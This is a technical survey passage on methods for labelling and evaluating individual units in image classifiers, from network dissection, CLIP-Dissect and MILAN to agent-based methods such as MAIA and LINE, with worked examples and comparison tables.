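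The evidence comes from only one early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Klindt and colleagues chose an early layer because their similarity measure agreed with human judgements better there than in later layers. The score may also favour clustering, since grouping images by similar activations is likely to put images that look alike together. But together with Fong and Vedaldi's results, the study casts doubt on whether single units are the best directions, even if they are far better than random ones.

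### The 2020 revision

Network dissection with hand-marked regions works only on the few image collections that have them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead used a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts which concepts each pixel shows. According to their project page, this allows dissection with the kind of images the classifier was trained on. It also works for networks that generate images, since those images can't be annotated in advance.

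| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the regions | Human annotators, except for colours | A segmentation model, with a fixed rule for colours |
| Images | Broden | Held-out images from the classifier's own collection |
| Active positions | 0.5% | 1% |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| IoU cut-off | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Largest share of pixels a concept can cover and still reach the cut-off | 12.5% | 25% |

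The new vocabulary is less varied than its size suggests. It has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, which add up to two fewer than the stated total, and it has no scenes or textures. Most of the parts are simply halves of objects, because Bau and colleagues divided each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves to detect units that respond to only one end of an object. The 335 objects give 1,340 halves, which leaves only about 112 ordinary parts.

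The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages give rare concepts the same weight as common ones, so the model may do much better on trees and walls than on unusual objects. Still, a unit could lose its label because the segmentation model misses the concept. Segmentation errors can also raise a unit's score. For example, if the model marks white sand as "snow", a unit that responds to white ground in general will score higher for "snow".

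Bau and colleagues applied the revised method to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 types of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units matched fewer objects (28) and slightly more parts (25). They then used the labels in experiments that remove units from the network.

### The airplane unit

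Unit 150 of conv5_3 got the label "airplane", although the network had no airplane class. The network was trained on five aviation-related scene classes, such as "runway" and "hangar", and not every photograph in those classes shows an airplane. The unit's IoU with the regions the segmentation model marks as airplane is 9.0%.

The fixed threshold may partly explain why the IoU is only 9%. Five of the 365 classes make up 1.4% of the images. Suppose airplanes cover 15% of the area of those images and appear nowhere else. They would then cover about 0.2% of all pixels, but the threshold makes the unit active on 1% of positions, so the highest possible IoU would be 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. An IoU of 9% would then mean that the unit is active on about half of the airplane area and that about nine tenths of its active region lies on something else. A higher threshold might remove much of the active region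 outside airplanes.

The score also depends on the version of the method. In 2017, the best airplane unit in a VGG-16 trained on the same scene classes had an IoU of 0.150. We can't tell from the two scores which unit detects airplanes better, because the images, regions and threshold all differ.

Bau and colleagues therefore tested the unit's label on images from ImageNet, which the scene classifier had not been trained on. ImageNet has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They recorded the unit's highest activation anywhere in each image and predicted "airplane" if it was above 23.4. This gave a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

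This is good evidence that the label applies beyond the images used to find it, but most images that activate the unit may still not show airplanes. Among 100,000 ImageNet images, about 200 would show airplanes, because two of the 1,000 classes do. If the unit exceeded the threshold on 85.6% of these and stayed below it on 85.6% of the rest, it would exceed the threshold on about 171 airplane images and 14,371 others. Only about 1% of the images above the threshold would then show an airplane. A higher threshold would raise this percentage but miss more airplanes.

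### What a fixed vocabulary misses

Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is missing from Broden and hard to name. A unit may also respond to something more specific than Broden's labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool. If its active region covers only a thirtieth of the area marked "chair", its IoU for "chair" can't exceed about 0.033, so the unit can't receive that label even if every active pixel lies on a chair.

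When a unit responds to something outside the vocabulary, network dissection may give it the label of a similar-looking concept, which is the best match on the list. This can be worse than giving it no label, because readers can't tell from the label or the score that a better description exists. In AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, for example, people described one unit as "windows" and another as "horizontal lines", while network dissection labelled them "chequered" and "crosswalk". One of GoogLeNet's airplane units, with an IoU of 0.144, is also active on white ellipsoids. A unit labelled "dog" is also active on horses.

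A longer list of concepts would help, but somebody has to mark each new concept in thousands of images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, avoid this manual work by using a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. The user lists the concepts, and the model marks them in the images. The rest of the procedure follows network dissection, except that the labels are short formulas instead of single concepts. The user can inspect the results, change the list, and run the method again.

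They tested this on 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They sorted each unit's activations into five ranges and found the best label for each range, using three sources for the regions:

| Source of the regions | Mean IoU, weakest activations | Mean IoU, strongest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.219 | 0.070 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary | 0.215 | 0.065 |
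| Segmentation model with a vocabulary chosen by the user | 0.212 | 0.079 |

The three sources give similar scores, so an open-vocabulary model can apparently replace human annotators in this procedure. Each row measures overlap with its own set of regions, so the small differences between rows don't show which labels are more accurate. The columns differ much more, but weak activations probably cover larger areas, and large areas overlap more easily with common concepts such as walls and sky. This difference therefore doesn't show that labels describe weak activations better.

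Even an open-vocabulary segmentation model depends on the words the user supplies. It assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on the user's list, so if the list contains "airplane" but no word for a white ellipsoid, the model may mark some ellipsoids as airplanes.

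## Describing units with formulas, phrases and sentences

Network dissection gives each unit a single name from a fixed list. Later methods allow a label to be a logical formula, any common English word, a sentence or a weighted sum of concepts. With more possible labels, these methods can describe more units, but they are also more likely to find a label that fits by accident.

### Logical formulas

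In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the hand-marked regions, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score, but replaced the single concept with a formula that combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT. They labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, drawing on 1,105 concepts that included scenes, objects, parts and colours.

A formula marks a region of an image just as a concept does. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that shows either, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that aren't blue. The IoU calculation therefore stays the same. But there are about 12 billion ways to combine just three of the concepts, so Mu and Andreas use a *beam search*, which extends only the most promising formulas:

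1. Score every single concept, as in network dissection, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT. This gives roughly 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, usually ten concepts, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

The search can miss a good formula if none of its concepts scores well enough alone to enter the first ten.

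Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reaches 0.12, and one of ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, several kinds of court and parts of baseball grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, except football fields, and "bullring" was just the best match among the single names.

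Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Longer formulas added little. Some of this rise is automatic, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one. It is also easy to raise a low score with OR. Suppose a formula has an IoU of $r$, and the search adds a concept whose region doesn't overlap the formula's region. If a fraction $f$ of the new concept's pixels are active, the IoU rises whenever

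$$f > \frac{r}{1 + r}.$$

For $r = 0.05$, this is only 4.8%. A concept can then improve the formula even if the unit is inactive on 95% of the concept's area. A higher IoU therefore doesn't show that the concepts in a formula belong together.

Mu and Andreas checked this by hand for 128 random units. They found a meaningful combination of concepts in 69% and judged the other 31% polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units included:

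- 50 whose formulas contain related words, such as words for towers or for bathrooms.
- 28 whose words are unrelated but whose images have something visible in common. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit responds to vertical rails, which nobody had marked in the dataset.
- 10 that respond to a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The 69% depends on the ingenuity of whoever reads the formulas. Someone who didn't notice the rails would have called that unit polysemantic.

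These formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) covers the rest by grouping all of a unit's non-zero activations into clusters by strength, usually five. For each cluster, the method searches for the formula that best matches the positions whose activations fall in that cluster's range. A unit might have quite different formulas for its weakest and strongest activations.

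With five ranges, formulas of three concepts and a beam of ten, a plain search would take at least 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 times as long as network dissection. La Rosa and colleagues save time by first calculating the highest IoU that a formula could possibly have. Take an image where 100 pixels are active. Concept A covers 80 pixels, 30 of them active, and concept B covers 60 pixels, 20 of them active. The rectangles drawn around A and B share only 10 pixels. "A OR B" then covers at least 80 + 60 − 10 = 130 pixels and at most 30 + 20 = 50 active ones, so

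$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{50}{100 + 130 - 50} \approx 0.28.$$

The search can skip a formula without comparing the regions pixel by pixel if ten others already score higher. This shortcut never loses the best formula within the beam. However, the reader now has to make sense of up to fifteen concepts per unit.

### Any word on a list

Finding these formulas still requires images in which somebody has marked every concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any photograph.

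The inputs are the network, a collection of photographs without annotations, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The method has three steps:

1. Build a table $P$ with one row per photograph and one column per word. The entry for photograph $i$ and word $j$ is $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$, the inner product of CLIP's numbers for the two.
2. Run the photographs through the network and record the mean of the unit's activation map for each. This gives the unit a column of its own, with one number per photograph.
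3. Label the unit with the word whose column is most similar to the unit's column.

The definition of "similar" matters a great deal. Cosine similarity performs poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many photographs that hardly activate the unit. The best of the four measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried, SoftWPMI, gives a word $t$ the score

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + b(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

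Here $b(x)$ is the probability that photograph $x$ belongs to the set that activates the unit strongly, and $p(t \mid x)$, taken from the table $P$, is the probability that the word $t$ fits the photograph. A photograph with $b(x) = 0$ adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the sum. The last term favours words that rarely fit photographs in general.

Suppose one photograph has $b = 1$, another has $b = 0.5$ and the rest have $b = 0$. If "airplane" fits the first two with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, its sum is $\log 0.4 + \log 0.65 = -1.35$. If "sky" fits them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, it has a higher sum, $\log 0.5 + \log 0.7 = -1.05$. But sky appears in many photographs. With $p(\text{sky}) = 0.1$, $p(\text{airplane}) = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the final scores are −0.43 for "airplane" and −0.59 for "sky", so the unit gets the label "airplane".

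CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in just four minutes. It can also label units with concepts that nobody would mark as a region in an image, such as "graduating". In a check of 500 random units, its labels were a good match for 65.5% on average. When a unit responds to a simple pattern, the label sometimes names something more complex.

Unlike network dissection, the method loses all information about where a unit was active, because it reduces each activation map to its mean and CLIP compares the word with the whole photograph. If every photograph of a bird also shows a branch, the columns for "bird" and "branch" will be nearly the same, even if the unit is active only where the bird is.

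The labels also depend on CLIP's knowledge, which is a problem for specialised images. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and compiled 763 concepts with the help of two radiologists. About half of the concepts were specific to mammography. They found more clinically relevant concepts in networks trained on mammograms than in networks trained on other images. Fine-tuning a network for a particular task increased its coverage of some concepts, such as benign calcifications, and reduced its coverage of others, such as breast density.

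### Sentences

One unit of a scene classifier is active on grass with animals nearby but not on grass alone, so describing it takes more than one word, such as "grass near animals". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that uses a trained model to write such descriptions. MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted.

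The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks, showed each unit's highlighted images to three people and asked them what the highlighted regions had in common. They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train two models. The first, a captioning model, estimates the probability $p(d \mid E)$ that a person would give the description $d$ for a set of highlighted images $E$. The second, a language model trained only on the text of the descriptions, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would give that description regardless of the unit.

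To label a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions with the captioning model and returns the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

As in CLIP-Dissect, the second term penalises generic answers. "Animals" may be a likely description of the images, but it would also be likely for many other units. A larger $\lambda$ would favour specific descriptions more strongly, but would also discourage ordinary words like "the" and produce clumsy sentences.

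Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks left out of its training and measured how similar its descriptions were in meaning to human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioning model alone and 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection. The logical formulas scored only 0.01 to 0.03, probably in part because people don't write descriptions as strings of ORs. Hernandez and colleagues present these results as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

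MILAN sometimes makes odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, or leaving out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. It also sometimes gives vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", or describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. MILAN can label new units without further human work, but improving it would require collecting more descriptions.

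### Weighted sums of concepts

A formula or sentence about a unit's strongest activations doesn't describe how active the unit is on other images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), also by Oikarinen and Weng, addresses this with labels such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This label predicts an activation of 3 for a photograph of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both together, whereas "dog OR cat" applies equally to all three.

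The inputs are the unit's activations $a(x)$ on a collection of photographs and a number $c_j(x)$ for how clearly each photograph shows each concept $j$. These numbers can be class labels, or estimates from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method then looks for weights $w_j$ such that

$$a(x) \approx \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x),$$

with nearly all the weights equal to zero so that the label stays short. This is the reverse of the method in *Net2Vec*, where Fong and Vedaldi used many units to predict one concept. Here many concepts predict one unit.

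A weighted sum of concepts is fitted to all of a unit's activations, so it covers weak responses with fewer concepts than a set of five formulas does. It suits polysemantic units well, because a unit that responds to both dogs and cars can have a weight for each. However, it assumes that the effects of the concepts add up. If a unit responds only to grass with animals on it, grass and animals would each get a positive weight, and the label would wrongly predict some activity on an empty lawn. The concepts must still come from a list.

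### Methods that run experiments

None of the methods so far tests its label on new images before returning it. Someone who suspects that a "bird" unit really responds to branches would want to generate a picture of an empty branch and measure the activation. MAIA, short for Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, gives that job to a language model that can also read images. A version of its instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026) lists the operations available to the agent:

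- retrieve the photographs that activate the unit most;
- generate images from a text prompt;
- edit an image according to an instruction;
- measure the unit's activation and activation map for any image;
- display images and results.

The agent writes a short program that combines these operations, runs it, looks at the results and revises its hypothesis. When it is confident, it returns a full description and a short label. In *AnyBottle*, it has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. A successor called SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), makes the programs more flexible, for example by letting the agent reuse the results of earlier experiments.

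In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared MAIA with the other methods on late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each label fits each photograph and calculated the correlation between these estimates and the unit's real activations, where 1 would be a perfect score.

| Method | Form of the label | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
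|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Sentence | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Network dissection (2020 version) | One concept | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Formula | Three concepts | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Clustered formulas | Fifteen concepts | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| MAIA | Phrase | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One word | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear explanation | One concept | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Linear explanation | Two to four concepts on average | 0.29 | 0.32 |

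The linear explanations in the table use class labels. The version that uses SigLIP scored higher, but SigLIP also produces the scores, which may give that version an advantage. Oikarinen and Weng co-wrote this comparison and devised the two methods that did best, so independent confirmation would be useful. Still, human raters who judged which photographs fit each label also ranked linear explanations first and CLIP-Dissect second.

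Methods based on hand-marked regions were at a disadvantage here. Their vocabulary lacks most of the animal species that ImageNet classifiers have to distinguish, and the transformer's units had no activation maps to compare with the regions. Oikarinen and colleagues note that these methods might do better on scene classifiers or in earlier layers.

MAIA's result is disappointing for a method that can test its own hypotheses. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons. MAIA concentrates on images that activate the unit strongly, so its descriptions are too specific for weaker activations, and their quality varies a lot from unit to unit. In the first run it returned no description for about 10 of 100 ResNet units and 20 of 100 transformer units. It is also expensive. With GPT-4o as the agent, 100 labels cost about $65 for the ResNet and $116 for the transformer, including the repeated runs.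 These scores don't separate the method's weaknesses from GPT-4o's, and newer language models may well make a better agent.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a simpler loop. Instead of writing programs, the language model only suggests the next concept to test. The method keeps a scoreboard of concepts, which starts with the five ImageNet classes that activate the unit most and five random ones. Each round works as follows:

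1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it, with varied lighting and camera angles.
3. The classifier processes the pictures, and the unit's mean activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that summarises the best ones, and the method returns the concept with the highest score. The language model is small (Llama 3.1 8B). The method does not need access to the classifier's weights or gradients. Generating the roughly one hundred pictures it needs per unit takes up most of the computing time.

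One trace follows unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The second proposal, "flat surface", scored only 0.11. The third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored nearly as high. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The unit's final label is "weightlifting", which is a good improvement on "pool table" but doesn't explain why pool tables activate the unit more than dumbbells do. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the best-scoring idea and neglect other things that a polysemantic unit responds to. The search also wasted three of its ten rounds on concepts that were already on the scoreboard.

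LINE was compared with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units from each of six networks. INVERT picks the class name that best separates images with high activations from images with low ones, and Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise captions of the most active image crops. The comparison did not include MAIA. The AUC in the table is the probability that a generated image of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so chance level is 0.5.

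| Method | AUC | Correlation with activations on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE without the loop | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE's lead in AUC comes partly from how it chooses labels. It generates images and measures activations, which is almost what the AUC test does. The test also uses the same image generator, although LINE still scored 0.93 with a different one. Correlation is a fairer measure, and the loop makes almost no difference to it. Taking the best concept from the initial scoreboard gave a correlation of 0.045 and did better than the full method on three of the six networks. The experiments seem to find concepts that activate the unit more strongly but don't describe its overall behaviour much better.

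Zaigrajew and colleagues also found far lower correlations than Oikarinen and colleagues did. For CLIP-Dissect on the final pooled units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, they found 0.03, compared with Oikarinen and colleagues' 0.19, although both groups used SigLIP and the same photographs. The difference probably comes from how each group turned SigLIP's output into predictions, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

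### Concepts whose absence activates a unit

All these methods mainly look for things whose presence activates a unit. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that also depend on something being absent. In the paper's definition, a unit *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

This needs only a negative weight and something else to activate the unit. Let $s$ be the strength of features typical of an Irish setter and $p$ the strength of features typical of a spaniel, and compare the units

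$$u_1 = s \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 = s - p.$$

If $s$ can be at most 5, both units reach their maximum of 5 when the setter features are strong and there are no spaniel features. Feature visualization will therefore give the same image for both, and their top photographs will also look alike. These images don't reveal that spaniels affect $u_2$, because its best image has none. But on a photograph with $s = 3$ and $p = 2$, the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 1.

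Hesse and colleagues propose searching for the image that *minimizes* the unit's activation, or looking at the image patches with the lowest activations. For $u_2$, these show spaniels. Both methods need the values before ReLU, because a photograph with $s = 0$ and $p = 3$ gives $u_2 = -3$, which ReLU turns into zero, the same value as for a blank wall. Linear explanations fitted to activations after ReLU can miss the effect for the same reason. *Feature Visualization* had already shown minimizing images, but Hesse and colleagues were the first to interpret them as absences in this way.

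To see how common this is, they took the 100 photographs that activate each unit most in the last layer of three ImageNet networks, before the classifier's output. They then pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a corner of each photograph and measured the mean activation:

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
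| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The patch covers only about 5% of a typical input, yet the least activating patches reduced activation by more than two thirds in VGG-19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50. Random patches reduced it by about a tenth, so the damage to the image can't explain the drop. But the least activating patches are an extreme choice, and someone still has to decide which concept in a patch suppresses the unit.

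In a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the NOT means that the unit's active region tends not to overlap with blue areas. Adding blue would not necessarily suppress the unit. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by pasting patches of the concepts that follow NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas into images. The mean activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units, and there was no difference in ResNet-50.

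Absences seem to be useful for telling similar classes apart. One ResNet-50 unit that matters for the class "Border Collie" responds to features of that breed and is suppressed by features of another breed, the Leonberger. Absences can also carry a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then used a known technique to stop the network from treating the patch as evidence for "benign". The network still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant", and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. Discouraging both shortcuts raised this to 43%. Someone who looked only for what activates the "malignant" output would not have found the second shortcut.

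### Labelling units or autoencoder latents

Most of these methods need only an activation for each image, so they work for the latents of a sparse autoencoder as well as for units. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Hyland, 2025) automatically labels the latents of MAIRA-2, a model that processes both radiology images and text. The labels included pacemakers, tube placement, an enlarged heart and changes between successive scans. *AnyBottle* also labels latents, using the MAIA agent.

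In a 2025 image-generation experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues, single units did better for convolutional networks and latents for vision transformers. The experiment tested which components carry the information behind the classifier's answer, so it is only indirect evidence of which are easier to describe.

LINE's 2026 results show a similar pattern for units, though it didn't label latents. In ResNet-50, a unit's mean activation on images of the labelled concept was 5.3 standard deviations above its mean on ordinary photographs, compared with only 2.1 in a vision transformer trained on the same images. So even with the best label the search could find, the transformer's units responded less distinctively to the labelled concept.

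How hard a transformer's units are to describe may depend on where they are in the network, however. LINE's results are for the output of the transformer's encoder, where the results of many layers are added together. Oikarinen and colleagues labelled units inside one of the last layers and found them no harder to describe than the ResNet's. Linear explanations that used two concepts on average reached a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the ResNet, whose explanations used more than four. One possible reason is that each unit inside the layer, unlike those in the summed output, passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes training more likely to assign a feature to a single unit.

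The choice may also affect which labelling method works best. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models, such as MAIA, to do better on latents than on units, because a latent that responds to only one thing can be described well from its strongest activations. They didn't test this. There are usually many more latents than units, so cost also matters more. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid for MAIA, labelling 10,000 latents would cost between $6,500 and $11,600, while CLIP-Dissect could label them in minutes.

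## Testing whether a label is accurate

Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 images, 100 of which show balls, including 20 that show tennis balls. A unit is active on exactly the 100 images with balls. If someone labels the unit "tennis ball" and tests it only on pictures of tennis balls, it will be active every time, even though the label fits only 20 of the 100 images that activate it. The label "object" fits 900 images, including all 100 that activate the unit, but the unit is inactive on the other 800.

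Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the unit and $C$ the set that the label fits. The two tests measure different shares:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Coverage is 1 whenever $C$ contains all of $A$, so the right label and every broader label get a perfect score. Reliability is 1 whenever $C$ lies inside $A$, so the right label and every narrower one get a perfect score. Only if both are 1 do the two sets coincide. A test therefore has to look at the active images and ask whether the label fits them, and also look at the images that the label fits and ask whether the unit is active. (Papers call one of these shares precision and the other recall, but they disagree about which is which.)

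IoU combines the two, because

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{reliability}} - 1,$$

and so it can never exceed the smaller of them. Correlation also penalizes both kinds of error:

| Label | Coverage | Reliability | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

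Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most real labelling errors come from labels that are too narrow or too broad. For example, a label is too narrow if it names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

### Measures that use existing images

The most common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This measures only whether the label covers those images. Raters who judged network dissection's labels for AlexNet, for example, could have accepted labels that were far too broad.

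Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN's sentences by comparing them with human descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this test assumes each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for a polysemantic unit or one that responds to a pattern with no name.

IoU looks in both directions, but it requires a threshold that divides activations into "active" and "inactive". It then treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one ten times higher. Correlation avoids this by using the activations themselves. If $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $c_i$ is the probability that the label fits that image, the correlation over $n$ images is

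$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. An image raises the score if both values are above average or both are below. The drawback is cost, since somebody or some model has to judge whether the label fits every image, including the thousands that barely activate the unit.

### Images generated from the label

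An open-ended label such as "curly dense coat" may have no annotated photographs at all. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by making the images. Their test works as follows:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, for example 50.
2. Record the unit's mean activation on each picture, and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two groups by their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, or by the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs.

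Output units provide a check on the test because their correct labels are the class names. Across four ImageNet networks, the true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

This shows that the test can distinguish a right label from an unrelated one. Distinguishing it from a nearly right label is harder, as the opening example shows. If all balls activate the unit about equally and the 1,000 images are the control set, a generated picture of a tennis ball activates the unit more strongly than all 900 inactive images and, on average, half of the 100 active ones, which gives an AUC of 0.95. A generated picture of any other ball does the same, so "tennis ball" and "ball" get the same score.

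Kopf and colleagues used the test to compare three labelling methods on late layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did about equally well, averaging AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88 across the networks. INVERT chooses its labels by their AUC on photographs, which may give it an advantage. MILAN averaged only 0.56, close to chance, but an image generator has trouble drawing its vaguer labels, such as "white areas". A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated images don't match it. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers, where units tend to respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

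*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIEVE, a labelling method that tests its labels with generated pictures. SIEVE first drops units without a clear preference, defined as those whose 99th-percentile activation is less than about ten times the median. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the active region and sorts the crops into clusters. It then uses CLIP to choose two concepts for each cluster from a fixed list. Finally, it uses an image generator to make pictures of each concept and records the *activation rate*, the share of those pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do.

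For one ResNet-18 unit, CLIP produced the candidate labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the method rejected the first. Its rate was still far above that of random probe images, which pass the threshold only 1% of the time. The rejected concept may be related to what the unit responds to, since beards and curly coats are both hair.

On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for network dissection. The comparison is not quite fair, because SIEVE's verification step discards every concept with a below-average rate and then recomputes the average from the rest. For example, if four concepts have rates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, this step raises their mean from 0.65 to 0.9. Without it, SIEVE scored 73%, still well ahead of the others. SIEVE also led on a network trained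 on satellite images (75% against 43% for CLIP-Dissect), even though the generated pictures looked quite unlike views from above. But the activation rate is a form of reliability, so SIEVE would also accept "tennis ball" for the ball unit.

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used the problem of narrow and broad labels to design two tests of the measures. Both tests start with a unit, its correct or best-fitting concept, and a list of the images that show the concept.

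- In the *missing labels test*, half of the images on the list, chosen at random, lose their mark. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the *extra labels test*, random other images receive a mark until the list is twice as long. This imitates a label that is too broad.

The score should fall in both cases. A measure passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test, both for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real units in vision and language models, for some of the 18 measures:

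| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (raters judging top images) | 99% | 0% | No |
| Reliability | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | No |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | No |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 88% | 60% | No |
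| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |

Three other measures passed: cosine similarity, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity has a separate weakness, since adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can change it a lot. Two other measures had mixed results, including one related to the score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its labels.

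Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that a unit is active on a fraction $p$ of the images, equally strongly on each, and that a label fits exactly half of these. The AUC between the images that the label fits and all the others is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{p}{2}}{1 - \tfrac{p}{2}} = 1 - \frac{p}{4 - 2p}.$$

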